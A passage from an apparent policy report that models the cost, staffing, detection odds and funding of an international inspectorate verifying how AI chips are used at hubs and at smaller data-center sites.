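| Four visits a year | 10 | 580 | minor | 138 | near 0 | 33% |
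| | 100 | 620 | minor | 146 | near 0 | 33% |
| | 1,000 | 1,050 | minor | 229 | 0.6% | 98% |
| | 10,000 | 5,390 | minor | 1,060 | 6% | over 99% |
| Sensors and one random visit a year | 10 | 730 | 7 | 175 | near 0 | 77% |
| | 100 | 750 | 7 | 177 | near 0 | 77% |
| | 1,000 | 870 | 7 | 200 | 0.2% | over 99% |
| | 10,000 | 3,530 | 70 | 762 | 2% | over 99% |

The figures for misuse depend most on the assumptions. The 90 percent figure for resident inspectors holds only if repeating a computation reliably exposes a false entry in the operator's register, which today's methods cannot guarantee. Inspectors would then have to repeat about 200 randomly chosen chip-hours a day at a site with a million chips, which a machine with 128 chips can easily do. The near-zero figures for sensors apply to cameras, seals and power meters. If trustworthy network monitors existed and could detect the forbidden run,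 the chance of detection would rise to about 75 percent at every site size, but nobody can yet say what that would cost.

Even at the hubs, inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of detecting the run, but usually too late. With a million chips, the run would be over before anyone had repeated the first chip-hour. Ten hubs of this size are cheap to monitor but dangerous unless operators also divide the chips into groups with slow connections, as described earlier. At 10,000 sites, by contrast, an alarm on the first day would leave eleven days to respond.

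Splitting the stock among more sites does, however, make the removal of chips easier to detect. To take 100,000 chips, a government could remove a tenth of the chips from one very large hub, but it would have to empty 100 sites that hold 1,000 each. If inspectors visit a third of all sites each month, they have a 33 percent chance of visiting the hub in time but are almost certain to reach at least one of the 100 empty sites. Inspectors of many small sites can therefore be fairly confident that nobody has taken a large share of the chips, even if they know very little about how any one site uses them.

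Permanent presence becomes unaffordable between 100 and 1,000 sites. Going from 10 sites to 100 multiplies the total cost by only 2.5, because headquarters and the work on the chips cost the same for both. Beyond 100 sites, nearly all the money goes to gates, camera rooms and trusted machines, so ten times as many sites cost almost ten times as much. The other two arrangements cost little more for 1,000 sites than for 10, because headquarters is most of their cost.

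For visits to replace resident inspectors, every possible run would have to overlap with a visit, so inspectors would have to return to each site as often as its chips could complete a run. For 10 million chips, that means about 315,000 visits a year regardless of the number of sites, because ten times as many sites would each need a tenth as many visits. These visits would require about 36,000 inspectors and cost €7 billion a year. Permanent presence would be cheaper for up to about 1,400 sites, or at least about 7,000 chips per site. If visiting inspectors noticed only half of the misuse in front of them, the probability of detection would be about 50 percent, even at €7 billion a year.

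### Where the two bills meet

Ten hubs with resident inspectors cost €163 million a year, excluding headquarters. A small site with one set of sensors and one random visit a year costs €62,500, so about 2,600 small sites, each with around 3,800 chips, would cost as much as the ten hubs. With four visits a year and no sensors, a small site costs €92,000, and the break-even point falls to about 1,800 sites.

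The next table changes one input at a time in the version with sensors.

| Change | Small sites that cost as much as the hubs |
|---|---|
| None | 2,600 |
| Four random visits a year instead of one | 1,300 |
| Twelve random visits a year | 530 |
| Two more cargo gates at every hub | 3,100 |
| Half as much staff time per chip at the hubs | 1,700 |
| Sensor devices and maintenance cost twice as much | 1,700 |
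| Sensor devices and maintenance cost half as much | 3,500 |
| Inspectors visit five sites per trip | 3,200 |
| Every trip takes ten field days instead of six | 2,100 |
| 100 hubs instead of ten | 9,600 |

Visit frequency affects cost more than sensor prices do. One more visit a year adds over a third to the cost of a small site, while doubling sensor prices alone would add only about a tenth. The number of hubs has an even larger effect. An agreement that leaves 100 hubs in place gives up much of the saving from consolidation, and almost 10,000 small sites would cost no more to verify than that arrangement.

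Extra gates add relatively few staff. At hubs with a million chips each, about 730 of the 980 field staff check halls and attend repairs and deliveries, while only about 210 staff the gates and camera rooms. For hubs of this size, an agreement would save more by having operators repair servers in batches than by closing gates.

At the break-even point, hubs and small sites cost the same to verify, but the chance of exposing misuse is 90 percent at the hubs and almost zero at the small sites unless network monitors work. If such monitors cost €100,000 a year per site, the break-even point would fall to about 1,000 sites, and the chance of exposing misuse would still be somewhat lower at the small sites. Small sites compare better when the chips must stay switched off, because cameras and meters can detect whether they are on.

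### A few hubs and many small sites

Most chips are already in large data centers and a small remainder is scattered, so no real agreement would start from an even split across sites. Suppose 20 large data centers hold 9.5 million chips and the other 500,000 are in 5,000 sites with 100 chips each. Resident inspectors supervise the large data centers, and the small sites get sensors and one random visit a year.

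| Part | Chips | Field staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hubs | 9,500,000 | 1,200 | €206 million |
| 5,000 small sites | 500,000 | 1,480 | €313 million |
| Headquarters | | 573 | €137 million |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 3,250 | €656 million |

The small sites hold 5 percent of the chips but account for 60 percent of the cost outside headquarters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as the threshold for supervision falls, because more actors become able to break the agreement, but they give no figures. In this example, lowering the threshold from the size of a hub to 100 chips roughly doubles the total cost.

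If the owners moved all 500,000 chips to one more hub, supervising them would cost about €11 million a year instead of €313 million. The inspectorate would save around €600 per chip each year, or €3,000 over five years, which is about a tenth of the purchase price. Consolidation would pay for itself in that time if moving a chip cost less than €3,000, including the lost work. However, the owners would be paying for moves that save the inspectorate money. Some moves may also be impractical. Scher and colleagues point out that many AI chips share data centers with ordinary chips, and that separating them might cause more inconvenience than monitoring them where they are.

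The inspectorate could also accept weaker supervision. Visiting each small site once a year, without using sensors, would reduce the cost of supervising these sites to €127 million. Inspectors would still have about a 16 percent chance of catching misuse at a single site of 100 chips, because a forbidden run there takes almost four months. That might be tolerable for isolated university servers, but not for sites that could work together.

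### Published estimates

Baker's is the only comparable published estimate of the overall cost of inspecting AI chips. Its upper limit, ten times the IAEA's inspection costs, would be about €1.9 billion a year. Ten hubs would cost 1.6 times the IAEA's verification spending and 10,000 sites with sensors four times, so both fall well within Baker's range. Permanent presence at 1,000 sites would cost 27 times that spending, which exceeds the range.

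Baker measures verification partly by the number of items inspectors examine. If a serious violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year and the world has 2.5 billion chips, inspectors have to check 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one involved in the violation. At €77 each, the checks would cost only €4 million to €45 million. For comparison, Baker estimates that the IAEA verifies about 25,000 seals and 140,000 other items a year.

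The estimate here is higher than Baker's mainly because it includes the cost of keeping inspectors on site. Baker's inspectors draw one random sample from all the world's chips, which is the cheapest way to find a violation that continues for a year. With 10 million chips and a violation involving 10,000, the same formula requires only 2,300 checks a year. But inspectors have to travel to those chips, and they don't have a year to find a run that ends in three hours. Baker's estimate also relies on chips that record how they are used, as does Shavit's similarly low estimate of 232 inspectors.

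Baker's third measure, which the model above leaves out, is the cost of interrupting the operators' work, and it could be the largest cost. Baker makes the deliberately high assumption that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. The resident teams in the model check about 9,600 chips a day, so almost 10 percent of all computing power would be idle at any time. Chips worth €288 billion that last five years cost their owners about €58 billion a year, so the idle tenth would cost more than €5 billion a year, many times the inspectors' bill. If a check instead stopped only one eight-chip server for ten minutes, the loss would be negligible. Owners may therefore care more about whether inspectors can identify a chip without switching it off than about the size of any fee.

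The model also leaves out how much states value their secrets. Scher and Thiergart consider granting access to code an extreme sacrifice for a state, and granting temporary access only a slightly smaller one.

### Finding and training the staff

With sensors, 1,000 sites would need about 870 people, close to the IAEA's 848 safeguards employees. Ten hubs would need nearly twice as many, and 10,000 sites with sensors about four times as many. An international organization could staff any of these in the long run, but probably not the 26,500 people needed for a permanent presence at 1,000 sites.

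Training the field staff for ten hubs would take 45 years at a rate of two IAEA classes a year, each lasting six months and training 11 people. A new inspectorate would train more people at once, but even ten parallel classes of 25 would need two years. The draft agreement gives governments only 120 days to consolidate their chips. Gate staff could start after a few weeks of training, so an inspectorate could guard the hubs well before its inspectors could judge what the chips were doing.

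Inspectors also need to practice at real sites. Of the 78 courses the IAEA held for its safeguards staff in the year to June 2025, 34 were outside Vienna, mostly at nuclear facilities that member states made available. An AI inspectorate would likewise need data center owners to make sites available before it had any authority over them.

Pay may be a bigger obstacle than training. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the yearly pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000, and of senior machine learning engineers at leading AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million. Most inspectors at a hub would not need machine learning skills, because they search trucks and compare serial numbers. If a tenth of the field staff at ten hubs were engineers who cost $500,000 each, the total bill would rise by about €30 million, or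 10 percent.

A more pessimistic assumption comes from *Coordinated Disclosure*, a proposal for an American office that would receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) describes an office that would have 15 employees at $400,000 each and a yearly budget of about $8 million. If every employee of the AI inspectorate also cost $400,000, the bill for ten hubs would double to about €630 million.

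Keeping staff may be as hard as hiring them. The OPCW limits employment to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this already drives experienced staff away. With the same limit, an inspectorate for ten hubs would have to replace at least 140 of its field staff every year, more than six times the IAEA's current intake of new inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so the staff who stay would need frequent retraining.

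Governments could fill posts faster by lending their own staff. Among the 33 arms control treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, the bilateral ones relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. The United States and China could each send people to the other's hubs, as the Americans and Soviets did at Votkinsk and Magna. This would be much harder with thousands of sites in dozens of countries. For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organization that relies mainly on continuous remote monitoring and sends inspectors when something looks wrong. In the model, that is the cheapest way to supervise 1,000 sites or more, but without network monitors it hardly ever catches misuse.

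### The bill compared with spending on AI

Most of these costs are small compared with the cost of the chips. The 10 million chips cost their owners €58 billion a year. The €301 million for ten hubs is about 0.5 percent of that, and the €762 million for 10,000 sites with sensors is 1.3 percent. Permanent presence at 10,000 sites would cost 85 percent as much as the chips.

Total yearly spending on AI data centers is harder to estimate. At the growth rate assumed earlier, owners added about 22 million H100-equivalents in the year to early December 2026. At the 2025 price of an H100, these would cost around $700 billion. Newer chips deliver more computing power per dollar, so owners probably paid much less for the chips, though they also paid for buildings and power. Supervising the whole stock in 37 hubs of a million chips each would cost about €740 million, or $810 million. That is a little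 over 0.1 percent of $700 billion, and would still be under 0.4 percent if actual spending were a third as high.

### Who would pay

Compulsory state contributions can be unreliable even when the sums are modest, as the IAEA has found. Findlay reports that the agency increasingly has to leave safeguards posts vacant, and that late payments by the United States and China largely caused a cash shortage in early 2024. These two countries would also have many of the most important AI sites. In 2025 the regular budget did not cover €10.3 million for supplying safeguards instruments or €3.2 million for training, in the hope that donors would pay instead.

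Raising compulsory contributions also involves bargaining. Developing countries have long insisted that any increase in safeguards funding come with a roughly proportionate increase in technical assistance. Countries with few AI chips might similarly ask for access to computing power before agreeing to pay for inspections of other countries' data centers.

A levy on operators would avoid some of this, and its revenue would grow with the stock of chips. For ten hubs, a levy of €30 per chip a year, about 0.1 percent of the price of an H100, would cover the whole cost, including headquarters. The inspectorate could also collect five years' levy (€150) when a chip is sold. A handful of designers sell nearly all AI chips, so it would have to collect from only a few payers, and the advance payments would provide a reserve. Owners of existing chips would still have to pay separately.

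The harder choice is whether to charge by the chip or by the site. In the mixed case, an equal charge of €66 per chip would cover everything, but the hubs would pay about €420 million more than their own inspection costs, partly for headquarters and mostly to subsidize the small sites. A fee per site would charge each owner for the work it causes:

| Chips at the site | Yearly fee per chip if the site pays €62,500 | Share of the purchase price |
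|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | €63 | 0.2% |
| 100 | €625 | 2% |
| 24 | €2,600 | 9% |

Such a fee would encourage consolidation, but it would also give owners a reason not to declare their chips. A university with 24 chips could save €62,500 a year by hiding them, and the inspectorate would have to spend more on searching for undeclared chips. A compromise would be to charge everyone by the chip at first, announce a site fee for later years, and help small owners pay for the move. In the mixed case, consolidation saves €302 million a year, so the first year's savings would cover a moving grant of €600 per chip.

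A levy would not make the inspectorate independent of governments. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing are all American, so one government could cut off much of the revenue by forbidding them to pay. Compulsory state contributions could fund headquarters and the search for hidden sites, which are needed however many sites owners declare, and the levy could fund inspections of the declared sites. Findlay also describes a proposal for a contingency fund to pay for responding to sudden nuclear crises. An AI inspectorate would need one too, because it might have to recount a country's chips when that country had stopped paying.
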